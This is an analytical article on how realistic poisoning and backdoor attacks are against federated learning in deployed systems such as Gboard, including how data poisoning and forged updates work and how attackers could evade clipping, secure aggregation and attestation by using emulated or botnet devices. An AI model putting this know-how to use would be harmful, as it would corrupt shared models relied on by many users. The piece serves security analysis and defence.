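# How realistic are poisoning attacks on deployed federated learning?

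## Federated learning, poisoning and the disputed assumption

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was produced, on many phones or inside many organisations. A central server coordinates the training and receives only the changes to the model that each participant computes from its data. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term in 2016. The survey also reports that Google was training parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple its QuickType keyboard and the recogniser for the phrase "Hey Siri".

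Whoever controls a participant can send the server a misleading change, and the server cannot check it against data it never sees. Researchers call this poisoning and have shown many times in simulation that it can damage a model. Whether it would damage a system in real use depends heavily on how many participants an attacker could control, and published assumptions about that number differ by a factor of thousands.

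### One round of training

Take a keyboard's next-word model, the kind that suggests "you" after "thank". Its maker has the keyboard installed on N phones. Each phone is a client, meaning a device or organisation that trains on its own data and sends the result to the server. Training runs in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps:

1. The server picks n of the N clients. It draws only on phones that are ready at that moment, which might mean charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
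2. The chosen phones download the current model and a small training program.
3. Each phone trains the model on its owner's text, nudging the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that it predicts that text better.
4. Each phone sends back an update, the trained parameters minus the ones it downloaded, and the server averages the n updates.
5. The server adds the average to the shared model, and the next round starts with a fresh selection.

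If θ stands for the model's parameters and u₁ to uₙ for the updates, the last two steps amount to

θ_new = θ + η · (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

where η is a step size that the server sets. Many systems give more weight to clients with more data, which does not alter the argument below. Plain averaging means combining the updates by their mean in this way, with no protection against extreme values.

Federated learning on phones is called cross-device. The survey's typical orders of magnitude for it are a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most phones therefore take part once or never. Cross-silo federated learning instead joins roughly 2 to 100 organisations, usually with all of them in every round, so that n equals N. For example, a group of hospitals would use it to train a shared model for reading scans without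 pooling patients' records. The most prominent production systems are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

Let M be the percentage of all clients that the attacker controls. The same M can represent very different numbers of clients in the two settings. One rogue hospital in a group of ten makes M equal to 10 percent, while one rogue phone among a billion makes it 0.0000001 percent.

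### Kinds of attack

A compromised client is a genuine client whose software or data an attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, but the training software runs as intended. On a phone keyboard, this could be as simple as typing the same nonsense phrase thousands of times and letting the phone learn from it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training software and sends the server a forged update containing any values they choose.

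Forging updates is a stronger attack than poisoning data, because real training software can produce only those updates that some data would lead to. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give the example of max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will make the software report a slope of 7, but a forger can report 7 anyway. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants and found that 8 of them could plant a false completion with 50 percent success by sending forged updates. Achieving the same result through poisoned data alone took 400. However, corrupting a phone's data requires much less access than breaking into its software, so an attacker can plausibly do it to more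 phones.

Attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on inputs in general, so the keyboard's suggestions get worse for everyone. A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose while it works normally on others. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". An attacker can pursue either aim with poisoned data or forged updates.

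Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect than backdoors, because they lower overall performance, while the operator of a backdoored model does not know which phrase to test. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident of this. An operator whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy has no independent way to know that it would have reached 85 without the attack.

### How one update can ruin an average

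Suppose the model has a single parameter and three phones take part in a round. Honest training on each would give updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and their mean is 1.0. Now an attacker controls the third phone and wants the mean to be −10. The forged update only has to be −32.2:

(1.0 + 1.2 − 32.2)/3 = −10

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that a single client can force the result to any value U whenever a server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum. For a plain average of n updates, the client sends n times U, minus the sum of everyone else's updates. Hitting U exactly requires knowing what the others sent, but an attacker who sends n times U comes close. Sending −30 in the example gives a mean of about −9.3. Adding honest phones does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can multiply by a larger number.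 In a round of 1,000 phones, an update of −10,000 has about the same effect.

The simplest remedy is a cap on size. Norm bounding, also called norm clipping, shrinks any update whose length exceeds a fixed threshold before averaging. For an update u and a threshold τ, the server replaces u with

u · min(1, τ/‖u‖)

‖u‖ is the norm, or length, of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length is at most τ, the minimum is 1 and the update stays the same. Otherwise, the server scales every entry down by the same factor, which reduces the update's length to τ without changing its direction.

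With one parameter, the length is just the number without its sign. Set τ to 1.5 and rerun the attack. The honest updates of 1.0 and 1.2 pass untouched, while −32.2 becomes −1.5. The mean is now

(1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.23

The model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with three honest phones. If the attacker controls two of the three phones, the mean becomes (1.0 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.67, and the model moves backwards. In general, m malicious clients in a round of n can contribute at most mτ/n to the average. Here, one forged update among 1,000 contributes at most 0.0015. Once a server bounds norms, an attacker with few clients can no longer compensate by sending larger updates, which is why M matters so much in the debate.

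The bound limits what an attacker can do in a single round, but an attacker who learns τ can send updates exactly that long, as Sun and colleagues assume in their tests, and aim them carefully over several rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that worked under a tight bound with few opportunities to attack, and concludes that norm bounding is necessary but must be combined with other defenses. Norm bounding can also weaken legitimate contributions, since a threshold of 1.0 in the example would have trimmed the honest update of 1.2 as well.

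Robust aggregation goes further and replaces the mean with a rule that discards or weakens updates far from the rest. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. In the attacked example, it would drop −32.2 and 1.2 and return 1.0. Multi-Krum, a refinement of Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule, averages only updates that are close to many others.

### The disputed assumption

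Papers that attack or defend these rules must decide how many clients are malicious. In the influential *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 clients, gave the attacker control of 20 by default, and had all 100 take part in every round. Under Krum, their forged updates raised a digit-recognition model's error rate from 11 to 75 percent. They kept the attacker's share below one half, reasoning that a majority could easily manipulate the model.

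That ceiling exists because a rule that trusts whatever most clients agree on must fail once most clients are malicious. Krum's guarantee, for example, holds only if n > 2f + 2, where n is the total number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. Testing a rule near its breaking point is a reasonable way to learn how strong it is, but it doesn't show how many clients an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that the field had come to confuse the strength of a rule with the capability of attackers. In the earlier work on untargeted poisoning that they reviewed, 20 to 50 percent of clients were malicious, and the total number of clients ranged from 50 to 100.

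They use Google's keyboard, Gboard, as an example. It had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of its clients would control 250 million Android phones. To send forged updates from them, the attacker would have to buy and modify the phones, rent a huge network of hacked ones, or slip malicious code into a popular app, and then hide all of it from anti-malware software. They add that someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. They put realistic values of M at no more than 0.1 percent for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, and their experiments at such levels led them to conclude that defenses that need little computation, like norm bounding, are enough. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they had knowledge of production systems that outsiders lack and also an interest in the answer.

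The figure of one billion is old and rounded. Android Central's *Gboard hits 10 billion downloads* reported in early 2025 that Gboard had passed 10 billion downloads on Google's app store, but that is about twice the number of smartphones in use, so many downloads must be repeats. A better count of active phones would change the numbers in the illustration without weakening its point.

Despite the criticism, some recent papers still assume that a large share of clients may be malicious. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests a defense with 50 to 150 clients, up to 45 percent of them malicious. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes a share of up to 30 percent as a "realistic threat model", and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows any share below half and calls the setting standard. Some attack papers have moved partly toward larger simulations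 and smaller malicious shares. *XFED* (2026) includes a simulation of 10,000 clients, with 1 percent chosen per round and malicious shares ranging from 1 to 30 percent.

The critics also disagree on what share of compromised clients to assume instead. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also rejects 20 to 50 percent as unrealistic, but adopts 1 to 10 percent as practical. That range is at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for forged updates, and on a keyboard with a billion installations it would mean 10 to 100 million phones.

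Cao and Gong (2022) gave the most direct reply in *MPAF*. They accept that compromising a large fraction of genuine phones costs too much, but they make two other arguments. The first is that security concerns the worst case. If the server happens to pick a compromised phone near the end of training, later rounds have little time to repair the damage. In their view, even a small chance of this refutes the claim that plain averaging is robust. This argument is sound for plain averaging, as the example with −32.2 suggests. It is weaker once the server bounds norms, because a single late update can then move the model only slightly. It also doesn't support the assumption that M is 20 percent, because it needs only one malicious phone that happens to be picked late.

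Their other answer challenges the critics' arithmetic. An attacker need not break into anyone's phone, but can instead enrol fake clients, which have no real user behind them. One computer can run many emulators, programs that imitate an Android phone. The attacker fully controls each one and has no anti-malware software to evade, an advantage that *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also stresses. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, call this a practical threat and use the keyboard as their example, with a laptop simulating phones that join the training of Google's next-word model.

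The cost of faking clients depends on how many an attack needs. Xie and colleagues illustrate the weakness of earlier attacks using one fake client for every five genuine ones. Against a billion phones, that ratio would require 200 million emulated ones, all enrolled without the operator noticing. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assuming that production systems already prevent mass fake enrolment. They wrote that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should first repair its device attestation, a check backed by the device's maker or platform that a request comes from genuine hardware and unmodified software. Whether Cao and Gong's reply succeeds therefore depends on whether operators of deployed systems use such checks and how many fake phones can pass them.

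## What descriptions of deployed systems reveal

Google, Apple and Meta have each published papers describing the cross-device systems they run. These papers deal with engineering and privacy rather than poisoning, but they report many of the population sizes, selection rules and aggregation methods that an attacker would face.

### How many phones train one model

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) published the first account of a deployed system, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, after Google's system had run production workloads for more than a year. The system handled about 10 million daily active devices across several apps. A typical round used a few hundred phones, because adding more sped up training less and less. The server invited 130 percent of the phones it needed, because 6 to 10 percent dropped out and others were too slow. Gboard's next-word model trained for 3,000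 rounds over five days on text from 1.5 million users, or an average of 500 users per round if nobody took part twice.

Google's rounds later became much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty language models and reports at least 6,500 phones per round in the final training runs. Google trains these models separately by language and country, so N for each is far smaller than the number of Gboard installations. Estimates of N range from 0.83 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

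Populations of this size matter to the dispute over M because the same percentage represents far fewer phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' figure of 250 million phones counted every Gboard installation. For the model used in Portugal, the same 25 percent is about 200,000 phones, which is still a great many. But their ceiling for forged updates, 0.01 percent, is 100,000 phones across a billion installations and only 83 in Portugal. An attacker who targets a small language needs far fewer phones, though the damage also reaches fewer people.

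Phones in small populations also take part more often. The Portuguese model trained for 530 rounds, which had about 3.4 million places for 0.83 million phones, or four per phone on average. In Brazil, 3,600 rounds had only 1.4 places per phone.

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, which trained a next-word model across about 100 million phones. In the paper's tests of ordinary rounds, 130 to 2,600 phones trained at once. The system can also work without rounds. In that mode, each phone sends its update when it is ready, and the server changes the model whenever it has collected a set number of updates. An update's weight depends on how many examples the phone trained on and how out of date its copy of the model was.

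Apple's account is less complete. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) mainly describes federated tuning, in which phones try different settings for an existing algorithm and report how well each worked. Apple tuned its news recommendations this way, using thousands of phones in each iteration. A dishonest phone could misreport its results, but it could influence only 6 settings in one run and 11 in the other. The paper also describes additions for federated learning itself, but doesn't give N or n for it.

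*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures and compares Google's older system with a replacement that moves training from phones to protected servers.

| System and task | N | n | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard next word, 2019 | 1.5 million users contributed | a few hundred | 3,000 |
| Gboard next word, Portugal, 2023 | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 |
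| Gboard next word, Brazil, 2023 | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 3,600 |
| Gboard Japanese, older system | 35.5 million available, 8.5 million contributed | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| Gboard Japanese, new system | 17.8 million uploads | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| Meta next word | about 100 million | 130 to 2,600 at once | varies; none in asynchronous mode |
| Apple news tuning | not published | thousands | 6 and 42 |

### Who may take part, and how often

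Google and Apple both require a phone to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network before it trains. Meta's software also checks conditions such as whether the phone is idle. In 2019 Google limited training to phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Apple includes only phones whose owners have opted in. Google and Apple also use device attestation to keep out clients that are not genuine.

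Google's server chooses among the phones that report that they are ready. Apple leaves more of the choice to the phone, which downloads a list of tasks and picks one at random, using a sampling rate that Apple sets for each task.

Gboard also limits how often a phone can train. In the models that Xu and colleagues list, a phone had to wait between 48 and 144 hours before it could train again. This limited each phone to between two and eight contributions per training run, depending on the model. Meta's software also records each phone's past participation, to make selection fairer.

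These rules restrain data poisoning more than model poisoning. The Gboard timer and the checks for charging and wi-fi all run on the phone. They still apply to an attacker who only types misleading text into the keyboard, but one who has rewritten the training software, as model poisoning assumes, could ignore the timer and report the phone as ready all day. To enforce the timer's limit itself, the server would need to recognise a returning phone, and Bonawitz and colleagues explain that Google wanted devices to take part anonymously, without authenticating users.

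Daly, Xiao and colleagues report that the server in Google's older system was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. An attacker could therefore improve the chances that unmodified phones would be selected by leaving them plugged in and connected. Selection was still an obstacle. Of the 35.5 million phones available during the Japanese run, 20.5 million never received any work, and another 6.5 million received some but never completed it.

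A phone is also excluded from a training round if it finishes late. The supplement to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* covers about 1.5 million training sessions. In 75 percent of them the phone uploaded its update successfully, and in another 22 percent it finished its work but missed the deadline. Chen and colleagues point out that deadlines are a problem for attacks that calculate a forged update from honest clients' updates, because the attacker has to wait for the slowest of those clients before starting the calculation and risks missing the round.

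### Why privacy requires clipping

A trained model can memorise parts of its training data, so keeping text on the phone does not fully protect it. Google therefore trains Gboard's language models with differential privacy, which guarantees mathematically that the finished model would be statistically almost the same if any one phone had not taken part.

The guarantee depends on hiding each phone's influence behind random noise. Under plain averaging no fixed amount of noise is enough, because a single update can move the average any distance. The server must first know the largest contribution that one phone can make. Training therefore clips each update to a maximum length C, which is the same operation as norm bounding with the threshold τ set to C. It then adds noise in proportion to C. If c₁ to cₙ are the clipped updates, a simplified version of the step is

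θ_new = θ + η · (c₁ + … + cₙ + noise)/n

The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of z · C, where the operator chooses the multiplier z. Google's algorithm, DP-FTRL, uses the same two ingredients but spreads the noise across rounds in a more complicated way.

For the British English model, Xu and colleagues chose a clip length of 5, with z at 7 and n at 6,500. One phone can move the average by a distance of at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 35/6,500, or about 0.005, seven times that distance.

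Privacy also explains why Google's rounds grew. The noise is added to the sum of the phones' updates, so averaging over more phones dilutes it. Xu and colleagues found similar accuracy when they increased both the number of phones per round and the noise multiplier about thirteenfold, from 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 to 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7.

The guarantee is much weaker against a group of devices. Xu and colleagues express it in zCDP, a measure in which a lower value means that one device can affect the result less. For k devices acting together, the value is k² times as high, so the Brazilian model's 0.45 becomes 45 for ten phones and 4,500 for a hundred. At 4,500, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Clipping still limits how much a hundred phones can add to the average in a round, but the noise no longer hides their combined contribution.

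This clipping is also hard to rely on as a defense because, in the published algorithm, the phone clips its own update before sending it. Two of the Gboard models used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server could not clip individual updates. The protocol does its arithmetic within a fixed range of whole numbers, but that range must be wide enough to hold the sum of all the honest updates. A single forged update can therefore contain values thousands of times larger than the limit for an honest one.

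Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers "well-behaved clients". That condition is reasonable for a privacy guarantee, but it excludes the clients that matter for poisoning. If an attacker poisons only the data, the client still runs the genuine software, so clipping still limits the update's size. An attacker who forges updates can skip clipping, unless the server can see each update and clips it again. The published algorithm shows no second clipping step on the server.

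### Was plain averaging the only rule in use?

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule that real applications of federated learning used, citing sources on Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank. This was nearly true if the alternatives are rules like Krum and the trimmed mean. Bonawitz and colleagues had reported that the main algorithm they ran in production was Federated Averaging, the weighted form of averaging common in federated learning. The systems described in the later Gboard papers also average updates, after clipping them.

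However, Shejwalkar and colleagues count norm bounding as a separate rule, and by that definition the statement was already too broad. Bonawitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that their platform offered optional techniques for differentially private training. According to Xu and colleagues, Google researchers reported in 2020 that they had used such a method, with clipping and noise, to train production language models. Apple's February 2021 paper describes adding noise to federated learning updates on both the phone and the server to guarantee differential privacy. It gives no clip length, though such a guarantee needs some limit on each update.

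Clipping has since become standard for Gboard. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the keyboard's formal privacy guarantees to 2022. By 2023 every neural next-word model in Gboard had such a guarantee, and Google required differential privacy for any new Gboard language model it launched. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty launched models. The policy does not cover every model Google trains with federated learning. For Android's text-selection models, for example, phones add noise themselves, but too little for a meaningful formal guarantee.

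This correction partly strengthens the critics' case, because Gboard adopted, for another reason, norm bounding, the kind of low-overhead defense they consider sufficient. But their argument about forged updates depends on the server enforcing the bound, which clipping on the phone does not ensure.

### Moving the training off the phone

Google's newest system largely removes this difficulty. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify which program is running. Google had already used them for analytics, which produces statistics rather than trained models. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard uses them to find words gaining popularity. The method later reached the Recorder app on Pixel phones, according to Google Research's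 *Toward provably private insights into AI use*.

Training with the new system, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe it, has four main steps:

1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a service that runs inside a trusted execution environment. It checks a public log to confirm which programs may use its data.
2. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to the approved programs, running inside trusted execution environments on Google's servers.
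4. The training program selects uploads for each round, computes the updates, applies differential privacy and releases only the protected model.

The raw data now leaves the phone, so this is not federated learning in the original sense. Google still uses the name because Daly, Eichner and colleagues had proposed redefining the term by users' control over their data rather than by where the computation happens.

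Because phones no longer send updates, an attacker cannot forge one. Someone with full control of a phone can still upload invented text, but the server's program turns that text into an update and clips it, and the attacker cannot interfere with either step. The attacker is therefore limited to data poisoning.

The server's program also decides how often to use each upload. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the older system's timer let a phone contribute up to eight times, while the new schedule allowed up to three. However, more phones now contribute. The Japanese run used all of the 17.8 million uploads it had collected in about six days, so it would have included any poisoned upload that arrived in time.

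The protection also keeps Google from reading the uploads, so it cannot inspect suspicious ones by hand. Any screening has to happen inside the approved program. Daly, Xiao and colleagues allow operators to keep private a step that processes each user's data separately. A filter placed there could screen uploads without exposing its rules to attackers. They do not propose such a filter, and they mention poisoning only in passing, when they describe Intel's OpenFL, which uses protected hardware on the clients so that the server can check which code produced an update.

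Daly, Xiao and colleagues tested the new system on Gboard models of up to 10 million parameters. Clients can still forge updates in any system where they compute the updates themselves, including the designs that Apple and Meta published in 2021.

### What platforms offer and what deployments switch on

Google built its own system, but most organisations do not, and they can start from an existing software platform instead. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 of these platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. All 14 list Federated Averaging as an aggregation method, and five list no other. Only three list a robust rule as a security guarantee. IBM's platform has Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower have both Krum and Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers of commercial platforms have largely ignored the defenses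 that researchers propose.

The survey is better evidence about software libraries than about deployments. It classes six of the 14 platforms as only simulators, which researchers use to imitate many clients on a few machines. Of the eight meant for real use, two list a robust rule. The survey omits the systems that Apple and Meta built for themselves, and it covers Google only through TensorFlow Federated, which it classes as a simulator.

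A platform can also have some protection even if its security entry is blank. The survey lists no security guarantee for TensorFlow Federated, but Xu and colleagues report that Google has published a compatible version of DP-FTRL, an algorithm that relies on clipping. The same may be true of other platforms, since nine of the 11 with no listed security guarantee list differential privacy, which requires some limit on each client's influence. The survey does not address whether each platform's server enforces that limit on a dishonest client.

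Operators may also leave a listed feature unused. Secure aggregation was an option in Google's system by 2019, but Xu and colleagues used it for only two of their more than twenty models and found that it slowed training noticeably. Operators have more reason to hesitate over Krum. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with no attack under way, Krum reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 86.6 to 46.9 percent, while norm bounding did not reduce accuracy. Few users may therefore turn Krum on, even if their platform includes it.

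### What operators leave out

The companies that wrote these accounts have reasons to be selective. Publishing the rules that detect abuse would help people get around them, so Google or Apple may have defenses that no paper mentions. The companies may also have left out weaknesses. Bonawitz and colleagues note that attestation does not stop content farms from using genuine, unmodified phones to steer a model, but they leave this threat outside the scope of their paper.

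Descriptions of deployed systems include two routine checks that could expose some attacks. Google monitors training for unusual patterns, such as a rise in errors or dropouts, and tests each new model on live users before a full launch. In the 2026 trial, Google sent each version of the keyboard model to 3.5 million devices and measured how fast people typed and how often they corrected its suggestions. A model that poisoning had made clearly worse would probably fail such a test, but a backdoor on one rare phrase would barely affect either measure.

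Google's papers report neither poisoning attempts against these systems nor any search for them. The privacy protections also make attempts harder to detect. With secure aggregation, Google sees only the sum of thousands of updates, and with the new system it cannot read the training data. A small attack could leave little trace, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

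## How many devices an attacker could control, and with what access

When phones compute their own updates, an attacker who controls some of them can try to poison the model. How many phones the attacker can control depends partly on the access the attack needs. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore first asked which kinds of attacker make sense, then estimated how many clients each could control.

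### Eight kinds of attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability. The objective depends on whether the attacker wants the service to fail for ordinary users or wants doctored inputs to get past it, whether the errors should affect some inputs or all of them, and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. They assume the objective is untargeted poisoning, in which any error on any ordinary input will do. They also assume that the attacker can read the data only on compromised clients, since reading everyone's would be unrealistic.

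The remaining three distinctions are whether the attacker poisons data or forges updates, whether they can see the shared model during training, and whether they act once before training or keep adapting the attack during it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two of the eight combinations practical.

| What the attacker corrupts | Sees the model in training? | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
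| Updates | No | Once or repeatedly (two combinations) | Impossible, because a client that forges updates also receives the model |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Unreasonable, because the attacker could do more damage by adapting |
| Updates | Yes | Repeatedly | Practical |
| Data | No | Once | Practical |
| Data | No | Repeatedly | Impractical, because the attacker has no information to adapt to |
| Data | Yes | Once or repeatedly (two combinations) | Unreasonable, because an attacker with this access would forge updates |

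The reasons for excluding the last three combinations are debatable. An attacker might root one phone (gain the highest level of control over its operating system) and use it to watch the model while poisoning only the data on many others. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that seeing the model requires controlling so many phones that the server picks at least one in most rounds. But an attacker may not need to see the model in most rounds. In Gboard's Portuguese training run, phones took part about four times on average, so a single rooted phone could have revealed several versions of the model.

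An attacker could also repeat data poisoning without a rooted phone. Keyboard makers eventually release the models they train, so the attacker could check whether a planted phrase appears in the next release and change the poisoned text if it does not. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model a phone uses for its suggestions is not the one in training, so testing the suggestions does not reveal the current state of training. The attacker would therefore wait weeks or months for feedback, but could still adapt to some extent.

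These mixed strategies could make each compromised client more useful, but they would not give the attacker more clients. The limits on M therefore still depend on how hard it is to poison a phone's data or take over its software.

### What each kind of access permits

An attacker can poison data just by influencing what the phone records. Anyone who owns, buys or borrows the phone can do this. A malicious app might also do it through Android's accessibility services, which let apps read the screen and enter input to help people with disabilities use a phone. According to Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026), scammers most commonly take over phones for financial fraud and corporate espionage by persuading people to grant this permission. The app's text would probably reach the training data only if it went through the keyboard, like a person's typing.

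The poisoned text then passes through the genuine training program, which limits the updates the text can produce. In the earlier example, the slope of max(x, y) could only be 0 or 1. Many neural networks apply a similar function, max(0, y), at each artificial neuron, where y is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. If y is negative for every example on a phone, the slope is 0, and training leaves the weights in that sum unchanged. To change them, a data poisoner must first find examples that make y positive, whereas a forger can write new values into the update.

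Data poisoners can partly make up for this by loading each phone with more training examples. Meta's system, for example, gives more weight to updates from phones that trained on more examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the average honest phone's data at 50 to 1,000 examples and allow a poisoned phone up to 100 times the average, since a phone can process only a limited amount during a round. An operator can reduce this advantage by capping the number of examples per phone. A data poisoner cannot avoid the cap, because the phone's genuine training software enforces it.

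Android's separation of apps makes forging an update harder. According to Google's security paper, Android gives each app its own user identity and uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to isolate it from other apps. A malicious game therefore cannot normally rewrite the training code inside a keyboard app. The attacker has to root the phone or exploit a flaw that has a similar effect. Verified Boot, which checks the system software each time the phone starts, makes it harder for changes to that software to last.

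An attacker who overcomes these barriers also sees the current model whenever the server selects a compromised phone.

### Where 0.1 and 0.01 percent come from

Because of this difference in access, Shejwalkar and colleagues set a ceiling of 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning.

For both ceilings, the paper cites the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* and a document from Google's 2020 workshop on federated learning. Neither ceiling comes from a count of hacked phones. The paper attributes its practical ranges more generally to the same two sources and to Bonawitz and colleagues' description of Google's system. Shejwalkar's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, repeats the ranges and again bases them on the literature and on discussions about production systems.

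The ceilings are therefore expert judgments, rounded to powers of ten. Outsiders cannot check the reasons behind them as they could check a measurement, though those reasons may well be good. The paper's experiments allow for some error in the ceilings, since they include values of M up to 1 percent, which is ten times the ceiling for data poisoning and a hundred times the ceiling for forged updates.

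### What the devices would cost

The argument for the lower ceiling is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy and root phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate cost about $25 each. The table applies that price to all Gboard installations and to two of the language models that Xu and colleagues described.

| Population | Phones at M = 0.01% | Cost | Phones at M = 25% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
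| All Gboard installations (1 billion) | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 250 million | $6.25 billion |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Brazil (16.6 million) | 1,660 | $41,500 | 4.15 million | $104 million |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Portugal (0.83 million) | 83 | about $2,100 | about 208,000 | $5.2 million |

The cost of controlling 25 percent of devices is a strong objection to the common research assumption that attackers control such large shares. The true cost would be slightly higher, because the attacker's new phones add to the total. But at the same price per phone, about $21,000 would buy 830 phones in Portugal, or 0.1 percent of the devices there, so the price does not support a ceiling of 0.01 percent. A budget limits how many phones an attacker can buy, and their share of the total depends on how many other people use the model.

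The phones are only part of the cost. The cheapest phones might not have enough memory to qualify for training, and rooting a phone can cause it to fail device attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the attacker may need a skilled engineering team to work out how the training software operates and keep the malicious version compatible as the app and its training tasks change. The team would cost about the same for 83 phones as for 100,000, so this expense protects small populations better than the price of hardware does. An attacker who only poisons data avoids this expense because the phones run the genuine software.

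Instead of buying phones, an attacker could rent a botnet, a network of hacked devices under one operator's remote control. *Fake or Compromised?* gives an example involving connected devices such as traffic cameras. It assumes that control of each device costs $1 and that 1 percent of the devices have the target app. If c is the price per device and p is the share with the app, each usable client costs

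c/p = $1/0.01 = $100

This example assumes that a botnet device rents for $1 and that 1 percent of the devices have the app. An attacker would then have to rent 10,000 devices, for $10,000, to get 100 usable clients. At $1 per device, renting is cheaper than buying $25 phones only if more than 4 percent of the botnet's devices have the app. The share with the app might be much higher in a botnet of phones, but it would be close to zero for a keyboard app in a botnet of traffic cameras.

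Recent evidence only partly supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' point that hacked devices have more profitable uses than poisoning, such as fraud or ransomware. *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, 2026) describes a botnet that mainly sells victims' internet bandwidth. Researchers at XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, counted more than 450,000 active devices on one day in September 2026 and estimated the operators' income at around 500,000 yuan a month. That is about 1.1 yuan, or roughly 15 US cents, per device. An attacker willing to pay a dollar per device each month could offer more than these uses earn, although phones with banking apps would probably cost more.

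Such a market already exists. The maker of one family of television boxes sold criminal groups access to its botnet and installed their software for them, according to Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026). It may be harder to find someone willing to pay for poisoning, which brings in no money by itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest one possible customer, a company that would profit if a competitor's model became slightly less accurate.

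### How common harmful apps are

Google publishes a measurement that can serve as a rough check on the ceilings. Bigdogburr (2025), a member of Google's team writing on a forum for business customers, reports in *Are managed Android devices really prone to malware?* that 0.009 percent of Android devices had a potentially harmful app in 2024. One of Google's fraud protections covers 2.8 billion Android devices, according to a daily.dev summary of Google's security report for 2025. At that rate, about 252,000 of them would have a potentially harmful app.

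The rate is very close to the 0.01 percent ceiling for forged updates, but it combines the victims of many unrelated attackers, and Bigdogburr notes that many of the apps pose no threat. Most importantly, a harmful app does not normally control the other apps on the phone, so only a fraction of the 252,000 devices would have given an attacker the access needed to forge an update from the keyboard app.

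In other respects the rate is too low. According to Google's *Android ecosystem security*, the published figures cover harmful apps from the Google Play store on devices that use Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner. This leaves out apps from other sources, which have historically been more dangerous. For 2017, SecurityWeek reported rates of 0.09 percent among devices that used only Google Play and about 0.82 percent among the others. Google (2018) also highlighted this roughly ninefold difference. The problem outside the store has not disappeared, since Google reports that its scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from other sources in 2025, though this counts apps rather than infected devices.

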